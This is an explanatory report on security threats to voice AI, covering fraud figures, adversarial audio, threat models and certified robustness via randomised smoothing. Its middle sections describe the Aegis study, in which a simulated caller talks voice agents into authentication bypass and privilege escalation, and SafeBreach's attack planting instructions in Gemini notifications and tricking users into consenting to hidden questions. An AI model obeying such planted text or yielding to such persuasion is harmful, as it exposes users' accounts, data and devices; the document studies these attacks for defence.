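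It is harder to tell how much voice cloning has added. A cloned voice should be especially useful for impersonation scams and CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss. Yet UK losses from both fell to record lows in 2025, which UK Finance credits to prevention and customer education. The totals don't separate scams that use cloned voices from the rest, so cloning could be growing while total losses shrink.

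The FBI included a section on AI in its annual internet crime report for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, and lists voice clones among the scammers' tools. PPC Land puts all reported losses at $20.877 billion, from 1,008,597 complaints, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

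Most of that money had little to do with voice systems. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, which leaves about $261 million for everything else. The total also includes calls in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress, as AARP notes, but these deceive people rather than voice systems.

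The FBI accepts that its AI figures may be too low. They cover complaints that mentioned AI, and a victim who didn't realise a voice was synthetic would have had no reason to mention it.

The most alarming figures for call centres come from Pindrop, which sells them fraud detection. Pindrop analysed more than 1.2 billion calls and reported that deepfake activity rose 680% in 2024. A later analysis of more than 50 of its large US customers found a rise of 1,210%, with combined losses of an estimated $1 billion, according to CIO Dive. These percentages don't show how common deepfake calls are, since a rise of 1,210% could mean an increase from 10 calls to 131 or from 10,000 to 131,000. Pindrop also has a commercial interest in the problem, although it sees calls that few outsiders can study.

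Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports Pindrop's account of bots that call automated phone menus, map the options and find out which ones trigger security checks. According to Pindrop, the bots also test whether stolen personal data is still valid and return later to attempt fraud. Synthetic speech has also become more practical for such calls. Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* notes that speech generation tools used to have a delay of four to seven seconds, long enough to make a conversation awkward.

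These bots make many black-box queries, but they study the whole phone service instead of searching for a sound that fools its model. Maria's bank locks an account after three failed calls, but a bot could still learn the menu without trying to log in. To catch it, the bank would also have to look for unusual patterns across calls and accounts.

### Talking a voice agent into breaking its rules

*Aegis* (February 2026) tested what an attacker could achieve through conversation alone. The researchers built voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, and ran them on seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o played the attacker, speaking in a synthetic voice and adapting to the agent's answers. It used five personas, such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly caller, and made ten attempts with each. An attempt ended after ten exchanges.

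The attacker had five goals:

- **Authentication bypass:** use an account without proper identification.
- **Privacy leakage:** obtain personal or confidential information.
- **Privilege escalation:** get an action approved that the rules don't allow, such as a large increase in a credit limit.
- **Data poisoning:** insert false information that the agent will later treat as genuine.
- **Resource abuse:** waste the service's time and computing power.

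An automatic judge used the transcripts to classify each attempt as a success or failure. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models, for agents that could read customer records directly and for agents that could only query the database.

| Attack | Direct access | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 9–18% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | 14–28% | 0% |
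| Privilege escalation | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Data poisoning | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Resource abuse | 37–72% | 45–71% |

The paper's text gives 20.8% as the highest rate for authentication bypass with direct access, but its results table has no figure above 18.0%.

Restricting database access was the only control that the researchers compared directly, and it stopped the first two attacks completely because an agent can't reveal records it can't access. The restriction did less against requests that an agent could grant through its normal tools. Data poisoning even succeeded more often on all five models from OpenAI and Google, although the increases were under four percentage points and could be due to chance.

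The remaining rates depend partly on how the tests were set up and what counted as a success. In the bank tests, the attacker had valid login details for every goal except authentication bypass, so the privilege escalation rate measures what a caller could obtain after passing the identity check. The agent also had instructions never to refuse help or send customers elsewhere for basic enquiries, which probably made it more compliant. Its tool for raising credit limits could approve requests automatically in test mode, whereas a real bank would normally check them. Resource abuse included getting the agent to tell a joke or solve a maths problem, which costs the bank money if it happens often but is much less serious than a stolen payment.

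Three people then tried the same attacks on agents with direct access. They bypassed authentication 14% to 22% of the time, beating GPT-4o by three to five percentage points against every model. They had no clear advantage in the other attacks. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests automated tests may underestimate a skilled human caller.

The personas changed the average success rates by only a few percentage points. The researchers think strict operating rules reduced how much the agents responded to the caller's manner, but they didn't test agents without those rules. They recommend filtering suspicious requests, limiting repeated ones, monitoring conversations and passing risky cases to staff. These measures are sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how well they work.

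None of the attacks used noise or unusual sound. Even a recogniser that resisted all adversarial audio would have transcribed the attacker's words correctly and passed them to the same agent. For Maria's bank, query-only access and the £500 cap therefore matter more against this caller than training the model to resist noise.

### Planted words in a phone notification

An attacker can also take over a voice assistant without making a sound. In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the security company SafeBreach describes how its researcher Or Yair did this by sending messages to an Android phone. Google's Gemini assistant can read out notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. When a user asked it to, it also processed instructions that Yair had hidden in a message.

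Google had already defended Gemini against a related attack, in which planted text told the assistant to wait until the user said something like "yes" or "thanks" and then carry out an action. This attack failed every time Yair tried it. But Gemini did carry out the action if it had just asked the user about it and the user had agreed. Yair concluded that the defence probably compared the assistant's last question with the user's answer.

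The new attack made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't understand or hear. In one version, the question was in a foreign language. In another, it appeared on the screen as link text, which Gemini didn't read aloud. Gemini then asked a harmless question in English, and when the user said "yes", it treated the answer as consent to the hidden question.

In demonstrations, Yair used this method to open smart windows and save false information in Gemini's long-term memory. He also scheduled a daily task that read the user's recent messages, and made a phone join a Zoom call and stream video of its owner. Another attack, which didn't need the permission trick, made Gemini announce a fake message from one of the user's real contacts, even though the attacker didn't know any contact's name in advance.

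SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had blocked the attacks. The technique worked in a demonstration on a widely used product, but The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that criminals had ever used it.

The attack also exposes a weakness in spoken confirmation. A "yes" protects the user only if the user and the system agree on what was asked, and here the attacker controlled the question. A separate approval screen avoids this because the model can't change what the screen shows, but the user still has to read it. One version of Yair's attack relied on users listening to Gemini without looking at the phone, for example while driving.

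### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Most calculated noise relies on gradients, which show how to change each sample to bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that criminals have little reason to use them. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where people from industry remarked that real attackers guess.

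The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. The search covered all kinds of AI system, not audio specifically, and can't rule out later incidents. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited the lack of evidence that any attacker had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it based this on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

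The researchers then examined web pages from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages and passed them to experts. The vast majority of these differed from anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old evasion techniques. This is direct evidence of what attackers do, but it covers only pages the detector was uncertain about. A very successful attack might have made the detector confidently misclassify a page, which would have kept that page out of the sample.

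Effort is central to the argument Apruzzese and colleagues make. An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries. That measure can be misleading, as they show with a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and making the extra queries may have taken less effort than working for longer.

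Research papers seldom consider the money and effort an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost, and none measured the human effort.

Attackers also have to defeat more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, another of the team's examples, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and doesn't return an immediate result that an attacker could learn from. Similarly, a fraudster who gets past Maria's voice check still faces the agent's rules, the payment cap and the bank's other fraud controls.

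Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after testing products with millions of users. Although they had full access to the systems, they found that simple attacks were more likely than calculated ones and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary software that combined the outputs of several models. Even with full knowledge, attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, so the researchers recommended cutting off anyone who submits several suspicious inputs.

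### What access do attackers have?

The argument also depends on whether attackers can get the access that research papers assume. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for systems that let outsiders submit inputs, whether or not they also had the model.

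Query limits tended to be either very strict or absent. Outsiders could submit no queries to 36.5% of the systems and fewer than 100 to another 15.5%, while 15.6% had no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but eight of the eleven black-box attacks that the researchers used for comparison needed that many.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system with no query limit also permits an attack that needs 500 queries. About 24% of the systems allowed at least 1,000 queries, roughly the average number SMACK needed to find a misleading way of saying a sentence. These percentages can't be applied directly to voice agents, because the survey covered AI of every kind and fewer than 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance.

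The 4.1% probably also understates how much attackers can learn about a model. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) said they took models from third parties and trained them further. If the original model is public, noise calculated on it may also work on the adapted version, as it did with speech recognisers.

### Why the lack of reports may mislead

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim about gradients. One reason for caution is that a calculated attack may look like an ordinary error. If noise makes an agent record the wrong payee, the bank may see only a disputed payment and have no reason to examine the audio. Many organisations also lack the means to investigate. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped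 to protect their models.

How much the lack of reports proves depends on how common the attacks would be. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of being recognised and reported, independently of the others. The chance of no report is then

0.99ⁿ

for n attacks. It is 37% for 100 attacks but only about 0.004% for 1,000. Under this assumption, the absence of reports is good evidence against widespread use but weak evidence against a few dozen attacks by skilled criminals. If detection is worse than 1%, it is weaker still.

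Attackers also need less expertise once someone else has done the research. About half of the attack papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included public code. An attacker can calculate an AudioHijack recording within a couple of hours and then reuse it. But voice cloning has become cheaper, and it doesn't require a new calculation for each model. Published code makes adversarial noise more attractive to attackers only where simpler methods fail or earn them much less.

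An attacker doesn't strictly need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes to an input and keep whichever work best. Best-of-N jailbreaking does something similar with speech, without access to the model's internals. So "Real attackers don't compute gradients" could remain true even if criminals began using automated searches against voice systems.

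The most valuable targets may justify the effort. Suppose an ordinary scam call succeeds 5% of the time, while calculated noise succeeds 40% of the time but costs £20,000 to develop. If each success brings in £500, the noise earns an average of 0.35 × £500 = £175 more per account, so the attacker must try 115 accounts to recover the cost. If each success brings in £50,000, the noise earns an average of £17,500 more per account, so the attacker needs to try only two. These figures are invented, but they show how a payment cap can make a sophisticated attack unprofitable even when the model is just as easy to fool.

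*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, reviews eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It concludes that cheaper measures, such as restricting who can use a model or regularly checking samples of its decisions, would usually have been enough. The exceptions were cases in which the attacker could get hold of the model, because someone had stolen it or the company had supplied it to users. In one case, researchers studied an antivirus product on their own computers and found text that would make malicious files appear safe.

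Those exceptions matter for voice systems because companies often build on public models, and some assistants run on the user's own device. An attack using calculated noise is more plausible against these systems, or against an agent that receives digital files nobody listens to, than against a secret model on a bank's server.

### Matching the threat model to the system

The table gives the threat model that best fits each of five common uses of voice AI. Real incidents or fraud reports support the choices for phone agents, home speakers and voice logins, while those for meeting assistants and media-reading agents rest mainly on experiments.

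| System | Most likely attacker | Threat model that fits best | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agent | A caller posing as a customer, or a customer trying to get round the rules | Natural or synthetic speech over a phone line, in a conversation of several turns. The attacker hears the replies but has no access to the model, and gets few failed logins per account but can try many accounts. | In tests, persuasion alone sometimes worked. Ordinary speech also survives the phone line and gives an analyst little reason for suspicion. |
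| Home speaker | Someone whose broadcast, video or message reaches the home | Speech that sounds normal in its setting, or planted text. The attacker doesn't know the model, can't hear the reply and may get one try per device. | Broadcasts have triggered speakers by accident and on purpose. The owner may hear the command and the reply, so neither should cause alarm. |
| Meeting assistant | A participant, or someone who supplies a recording for the meeting | Auditory prompt injection that other participants accept as normal sound, with white-box access if the assistant uses a public model | People are listening but usually have no original for comparison, so an odd echo may pass where a strange voice would not. |
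| Media-reading agent | Anyone who can publish a recording or send one to the agent | Any sound at all, including loud calculated noise, delivered as a digital file. The attacker can prepare it on a public model and distribute many copies. | Nobody has to find the sound normal, and no room or phone line damages it. This is the strongest case for defending against calculated noise. |
| Voice login | An impostor with recordings of the customer's voice | A cloned voice over a phone line, with only "accept" or "reject" as feedback and a few tries | Cloning needs no access to the verifier, and a good clone may also convince a member of staff. Calculating a perturbation is harder without confidence scores or a similar model. |

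## What does a robustness certificate for audio guarantee?

Calculated noise is a realistic threat to agents that collect recordings nobody hears, and to systems built on public models. Researchers have proposed many defences, but testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it will stop a new one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many image defences that had seemed to work. A certificate covers every change to the input up to a certain size, including changes made by new attacks. The main way to obtain one for audio is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and certifies the answer the model gives most often.

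### How randomised smoothing works

Suppose a model f sorts one-second recordings into a few classes, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". A smoothed classifier g makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian: the change to each audio sample follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the change.

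An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the recording shifts every noisy copy by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the new copies closely resemble the old ones, so f gives nearly the same mix of answers.

The exact limit comes from considering the worst possible model. Suppose f gives the right answer on a share p of the noisy copies. The attacker's task is easiest if a flat boundary between the right answer and a wrong one lies directly in the path of δ. That boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The attacker must move the copies this far before the wrong answer gets half the votes. The certified radius is therefore

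R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and g gives the same answer for every perturbation smaller than R. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

For example, if σ is 0.01 and f is right on 97.7% of the copies, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.02. The right answer would still get at least 84% of the votes after a perturbation of 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can improve this formula without knowing more about f, because for any perturbation larger than R, some model with the same p would change its answer. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so the method applies to neural networks of any size.

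In practice, the program can only estimate p from a limited number of copies, n. It calculates a lower limit for p that has at most a probability α of being too high. If all n copies agree, this lower limit is

p ≥ α^(1/n)

The limit is always below 1, so the number of copies caps the radius even if the model never makes a mistake.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certifies g but runs the original model f to save time has no guarantee.

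### A certificate at 84 decibels

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied the method to one-second recordings of spoken keywords and five-second recordings of environmental sounds. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each clip and a failure level α of 0.001. At their lowest noise level, σ = 0.0025, a clip on which all the copies agree gets

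p ≥ 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931

R = 0.0025 × Φ⁻¹(0.99931) ≈ 0.0025 × 3.1984 ≈ 0.007996

Park and colleagues report a median radius exactly equal to this ceiling for both kinds of recording. So on a typical clip, all 10,000 copies agreed, and the number of copies, rather than the model, limited the radius. The medians at their three higher noise levels also equal the ceiling.

The radius means little without the size of the recording. The reported SNRs imply that the researchers scaled each clip to an average amplitude of 1, which gives a one-second clip of 16,000 samples a size of √16,000 ≈ 126.5. The largest certified change therefore has

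SNR = 20 × log₁₀(126.5 ÷ 0.007996) ≈ 84 dB

The environmental clips have the same median radius but an SNR of 91 dB. Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap to different waveform energies. All the clips have the same average amplitude, so the difference in length accounts for the whole gap.

Using more copies would help very little. With 100,000 copies instead of 10,000, the ceiling rises from 3.20σ to 3.81σ, which changes the 84 dB to about 82.5 dB.

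Adding more noise is more effective. At σ = 0.02, the median for keywords was 66 dB, and the smoothed classifier still gave a correct, certified answer on 92.1% of clips, compared with 92.3% at the lowest noise level. The model could probably have tolerated more noise, so these experiments don't establish the largest change it can withstand.

However, the noise must be much stronger than the changes being certified. Over 16,000 samples, the noise has a total size of about 126σ, while the radius is at most 3.2σ. The noise is about 40 times as large as the largest certified change, a difference of 32 dB. Certifying changes at an SNR of 30 dB would require noise slightly louder than the speech, and the model would still have to recognise nearly every noisy copy. For a five-second clip, the difference grows to 39 dB.

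### How far away are ordinary changes?

A change at an SNR of 84 dB has about 1/15,800 of the amplitude of the speech. Many changes that nobody would consider an attack are far larger. Doubling the volume is the same as adding a second copy of the recording, so the change is as large as the original and the SNR is 0 dB. If the speaker starts slightly later and the two waveforms no longer line up, their difference is √2 times as large as the original, for an SNR of about −3 dB.

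| Change to a one-second keyword clip | SNR | Size compared with the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the samples to 16 bits, as in an ordinary audio file | 83 dB | 1.1 times |
| Raising the volume by 1 dB, which listeners barely notice | 18 dB | 1,900 times |
| Doubling the volume | 0 dB | 15,800 times |
| Starting later, so that the waveforms don't line up | −3 dB | 22,400 times |

The figure for rounding assumes that the loudest sample uses the full range of the file and is eight times the average amplitude. The certificate covers a volume increase of only about 0.006%.

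A change outside the certified radius doesn't necessarily make the model fail. For example, doubling the volume of the original recording would have no effect in this experiment, because the program scales every clip to the same average amplitude before classifying it. The model's complete robustness to volume is therefore unrelated to smoothing. A guarantee for changes in pace or pitch would have to describe those changes directly instead of limiting their size.

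Known attacks also make larger changes than the certificate covers. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes an attack with an SNR of up to 57.2 dB. At that SNR, the change is about 22 times the certified size at 84 dB and 2.7 times the certified size at 66 dB. AudioHijack's changes to speech were even larger, at about 29 dB. The certificate therefore wouldn't rule out these attacks, but they targeted other models and might not fool the keyword classifier.

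### Why the radius alone can mislead

Park and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to warn that two audio certificates with the same radius can guarantee different things.

One reason is that the noise may be added to the features instead of the waveform. Their classifier uses log-mel features, which describe the strength of the sound in frequency bands spaced roughly like those of human hearing. Adding noise to these features gives a certified radius for changes to the features, which has no simple equivalent in the waveform. An attacker who sends a recording controls the waveform.

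At σ = 0.02, smoothing the features certified 68.4% of the environmental clips, and smoothing the waveform certified 65.5%. The two percentages measure different guarantees, and the gap between them is about as large as the reported variation between training runs and test sets, so the higher figure doesn't show that features are the better choice. For keywords, the waveform had the slightly higher figure.

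A reader also needs to know the signal scale to convert a radius into an SNR. If Park and colleagues had scaled their keyword clips to an average amplitude of 0.1 instead of 1, a radius of 0.007996 would have meant an SNR of 64 dB rather than 84 dB.

Software may process the recording after adding the noise, for example by clipping, which sets every sample above 1 to 1 and every sample below −1 to −1. The certificate is then valid for the model and the clipping together, but not for the model alone. This is not a problem if the finished system clips recordings in the same way. Park and colleagues correctly explain that clipping does not change the set of certified perturbations, but they later write that it does.

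Clipping lowered the share of certified keyword recordings from 92.3% to 80.1%. Park and colleagues also found that clipping, or rescaling each recording by its loudest sample, made the effective perturbation about 231 to 351 times as large as the added noise. These figures probably result from the unusual scaling of the recordings. In a recording with an average amplitude of 1, many samples exceed 1 even without added noise, so clipping damages the clean recording.

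The sizes fit this explanation. For keywords, the effective perturbation after clipping was 272 times the noise, or about two-thirds of the amplitude of the speech (272 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.68). Cutting off the peaks of the clean speech can cause that much damage, but noise that faint can't by itself.

The result for rescaling doesn't match the formula in the paper, which restores each noisy clip to the peak of the clean one. The noise is so faint that this would change almost nothing and give a ratio of about 1, not 351. The higher ratio would fit if the program instead reduced clips with a peak of about 8 to a peak of 1, since 351 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.88. The warning about later processing is sound, but these ratios shouldn't be applied to systems whose clean recordings already fit within the limits.

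To prevent such confusion, Park and colleagues propose a reporting contract with four parts. Their keyword test would fill it in as follows:

| Part of the contract | Keyword test at σ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|
| The numbers that the certificate covers, including how the software sets the volume | One-second waveform at 16,000 samples a second, scaled once to an average amplitude of 1 |
| The perturbation | Independent Gaussian noise on every sample |
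| Any processing after the noise | None |
| The scale for the result | Median radius of 0.007996, equivalent to 84 dB |

The contract should also require a report of the number of noisy copies and the failure level. Park and colleagues report both, and readers need them to tell that the median radius was the largest the test could certify.

### Certifying a transcript

Smoothing needs one answer to win more than half the votes. This is realistic when a model chooses among 12 keywords, but a speech recogniser can output any sentence. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech. Each transcript then has 1% of the votes, so none can be certified.

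They therefore proved a guarantee about the word error rate instead of the exact sentence. Suppose the transcript of a noisy copy has an error rate below k, measured against some reference sentence, with a probability of at least p. If p is more than 0.5, then for every perturbation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

a noisy copy still has a better than even chance of an error rate below k.

Calculating this guarantee requires running the recogniser thousands of times for each recording, and Olivier and Raj describe doing so with large models as an open problem. The guarantee would also be weak for a voice agent, because one wrong word in a 20-word payment request is an error rate of only 5%, even if that word is the payee.

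Smoothing worked better as a practical defence that offered no certificate. Olivier and Raj trained DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech, ran it on 16 noisy copies of each recording and combined the transcripts by voting on each word. They then attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method, adapted to the defence.

| Version of DeepSpeech 2 | Word error rate without an attack | SNR of the targeted attack |
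|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |

The attack still made the defended models write nearly all of the attacker's words, but at the higher setting it needed noise about nine times as strong, which listeners would easily hear. The defence is therefore useful when someone is listening and could intervene, but much less useful for an agent that processes recordings with no one listening.

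Smoothing reduced accuracy more in a brief test on Whisper, described in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022). An untargeted attack at 35 dB raised the word error rate of one small model to 90.3%. Smoothing reduced this to 35.6% but raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Stronger smoothing led to higher error rates on both attacked and ordinary speech. The test did not include larger Whisper models, which might tolerate the noise better.

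### Certifying who is speaking

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, certify speaker identification, which picks the closest match from a list of enrolled people. Their method averages the lists of numbers that the model produces for many noisy copies of the recording. It then compares the average, g, with the references for the two closest speakers, c₁ and c₂:

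φ = (g · (c₁ − c₂)) ÷ (2 × ‖c₁ − c₂‖) + ½

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(φ)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. As φ rises above ½, the average moves further towards the closest speaker. In a simplified model with only two numbers per voice, where c₁ is (1, 0), c₂ is (0, 1) and g is (0.6, 0.2), φ is about 0.64, and with σ = 0.01 the certified radius is 0.0036.

The radii in the main experiments were also a few thousandths, for three-second clips. Korzh and colleagues don't convert them to SNRs, but if the clips had an average amplitude of 0.1, a radius of 0.004 would correspond to an SNR of about 75 dB. Their models withstood much larger changes in tests with actual attacks, although a stronger attack might have been more effective.

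Korzh and colleagues state that their method doesn't apply to speaker verification, which Maria's bank uses. Each certificate also covers only one recording, so if Maria says the same sentence again, the new recording needs its own certificate. The method doesn't protect against a cloned voice either.

There is also a statistical problem with the default settings. The method estimates the distance to each of K enrolled speakers, and each estimate has a failure level α. Korzh and colleagues give the overall probability of error as

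1 − (1 − α)^(K + 1)

With α = 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, this is about 67%. The real error rate is probably much lower because the estimates are conservative, but these settings don't support a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Lowering α to about one in a million would reduce the overall figure to 0.1%. This should be practical, since Korzh and colleagues found that α had little effect on their results, though they didn't test values below 0.0001.

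### Certifying a model that holds a conversation

Only one certificate for an audio language model appears to have been published. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) developed it in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* for a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Because the model can give endless different replies, they sort its replies into nine categories of intent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The certificate guarantees only that the category stays the same, so the wording may change.

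The method adds noise to the output of the model's audio encoder, so the guarantee covers changes to that output. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the certified radius can be at most 0.616. At a radius of 0.5, 47% of decisions were both correct and certified.

To relate this radius to sound, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated from sample recordings how strongly the encoder amplifies a change. By this estimate, which they acknowledge is not a proof, the certificate covers only perturbations at least 26 dB below the threshold of hearing. Even the weakest attacks they tested were louder, at 20 dB below the threshold, so the certificate covers none of the tested attacks.

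They also trained a version of the model to resist noise but ran it without smoothing. When the attacker's noise was at the hearing threshold, the share of attacks that forced the attacker's chosen response fell from 91.7% to 8.3%. This result is ordinary test evidence rather than a certificate. It is still much more useful to a company that wants to deploy the model, because the certified version has to produce and sort 1,000 replies for each decision, which is hardly possible in a live conversation.

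### What certificates are good for

A certificate protects against attackers who know everything about the model and the defence, as long as their changes stay within the certified radius. Discovering a better attack later can't invalidate it. It also gives researchers a fair way to compare models, because the result doesn't depend on how skilfully someone designed the test attack.

Rounding in computer arithmetic can make a certificate wrong even when the mathematics behind it is correct. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier that gets wrong certificates for this reason, and proposes a method that avoids the error. Even without rounding errors, at a failure level of α = 0.001, a company that certifies a million recordings could have up to about 1,000 wrong certificates.

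Computing time is the main weakness of smoothing, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Certifying one large image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Classifying an image without calculating the certified radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to prevent an answer with a perturbation just inside the certified radius.

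Certificates are therefore best suited to short recordings and a small number of possible answers. Maria's bank could smooth the part of its system that decides whether she said "yes" or "no" to a payment. If a "no" has a certificate, noise within the radius can't turn it into a "yes". Louder noise still might, and the certificate doesn't prevent a fraudster from saying "yes" in a cloned voice.

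## Can robustness to natural variation in speech be certified?

The 84-decibel certificate for added noise covers a volume increase of only about 0.006%, so it doesn't help a bank whose customers speak louder, faster or at a higher pitch than usual. Researchers have tried two ways to describe such changes directly. One sets limits on a few parameters, such as volume, speed or the cutoff of a filter, and gives a worst-case guarantee that the model's answer stays the same for every setting within those limits. The other draws settings at random and gives a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds how often the model gets the answer wrong. The difference matters most when someone is looking for a setting that fails.

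### Guaranteeing every volume within a range

Randomised smoothing usually adds noise to the samples. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, vary the setting of a transformation instead. Most of their tests use images, but one uses the volume of speech. Changing the volume by β decibels means multiplying every sample by

10^(β ÷ 20)

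The program makes many copies of a recording, changes the volume of each by a random β decibels, and returns the most common answer. The values of β follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already changed the volume by γ decibels, each copy's total change is β + γ. This only shifts the bell curve, so the formula for the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), still applies, where R is now a change in volume and p is the share of copies that give the right answer. If σ is 3 dB and p is 84.1%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1 and the program's answer stays correct for any volume change of up to 3 dB.

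Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 one-second recordings of spoken commands, 93 of which the original model recognised. The smoothed model gave a correct answer that was certified for changes of up to 1 dB on 92% of the recordings, 2 dB on 89%, 3 dB on 83% and 4 dB on 69%. (The paper also gives these limits as 1.12 to 1.58 dB, but those numbers are amplitude factors.) Park and colleagues treat a change in volume as added noise. Measured that way, a 3 dB increase, which changes every sample by 41%, has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8 dB, a much larger change than their 84 dB limit allows.

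The guarantee has gaps because audio files round each sample and cut off any that are too loud, so two volume changes in a row don't exactly equal one larger change. Fischer and colleagues estimated a limit for this discrepancy, but it held for only about 75% of recordings. They calculated the limit for changes of up to 3 dB, so it doesn't fully support the 4 dB result. Certifying one recording took 27 seconds and 60,000 runs of the model, which is too slow for a phone call. A system that rescales every recording to the same volume gets much the same protection with almost no extra computation.

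### Why speed and pitch are harder

The proof works only if two changes made in a row are equivalent to a single change. Speeding up a digital recording means calculating new samples between the old ones, which is called interpolation, so slowing it down again doesn't restore the original exactly. Rotating a digital image causes the same problem. Fischer and colleagues ignored this problem when they calculated safe ranges of rotation for 30 small photographs. For 14 of them, they found rotations within the supposedly safe range that changed the model's answer. A valid certificate has to allow for the interpolation error, which takes more computation or reduces the range the certificate covers.

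*TSS* (2020) provides guarantees for images under changes of brightness, contrast and position, Gaussian blur, and combinations of these. Gaussian blur is the image counterpart of a gentle low-pass filter, which muffles sound by weakening high frequencies, so a similar guarantee for muffled speech should be possible. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to changes such as defocus and pixelation, where applying the change twice isn't equivalent to applying it once at a different strength, but it certifies fewer images under these changes. Volume appears to be the only change that anyone has certified for speech in this way.

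Other methods calculate, without random sampling, a range that must contain every possible output of the model. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) does this for small speech classifiers, including the steps that turn sound into features. It verified 86% of the tested recordings against changes at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. These guarantees, like those in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025), cover only faint noise, not a faster or higher voice.

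### PV-VASM: bounding how often a detector errs

A bank may use a detector of synthetic speech to catch cloned voices. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, March 2026) presents PV-VASM, a method for bounding how often such a detector makes mistakes. PV-VASM needs only the detector's scores. It certifies the detector without changing it, so the bank can do all the extra computation before using the detector on calls.

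Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label, "genuine" or "synthetic", for a random variation of a recording. The detector is wrong when Z is below ½. PV-VASM uses the Chernoff bound, which holds for any positive number s:

share of errors ≤ average of e^(s × (½ − Z))

The quantity on the right is above 1 for every error and above 0 for every correct answer, so its average can't be lower than the share of errors. Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 99% of variations and 0.3 on the other 1%. The best choice of s is about 8.8, which gives

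0.99 × e^(−3.5) + 0.01 × e^(1.8) ≈ 0.09

The bound is therefore about 9%, although the true error rate is 1%.

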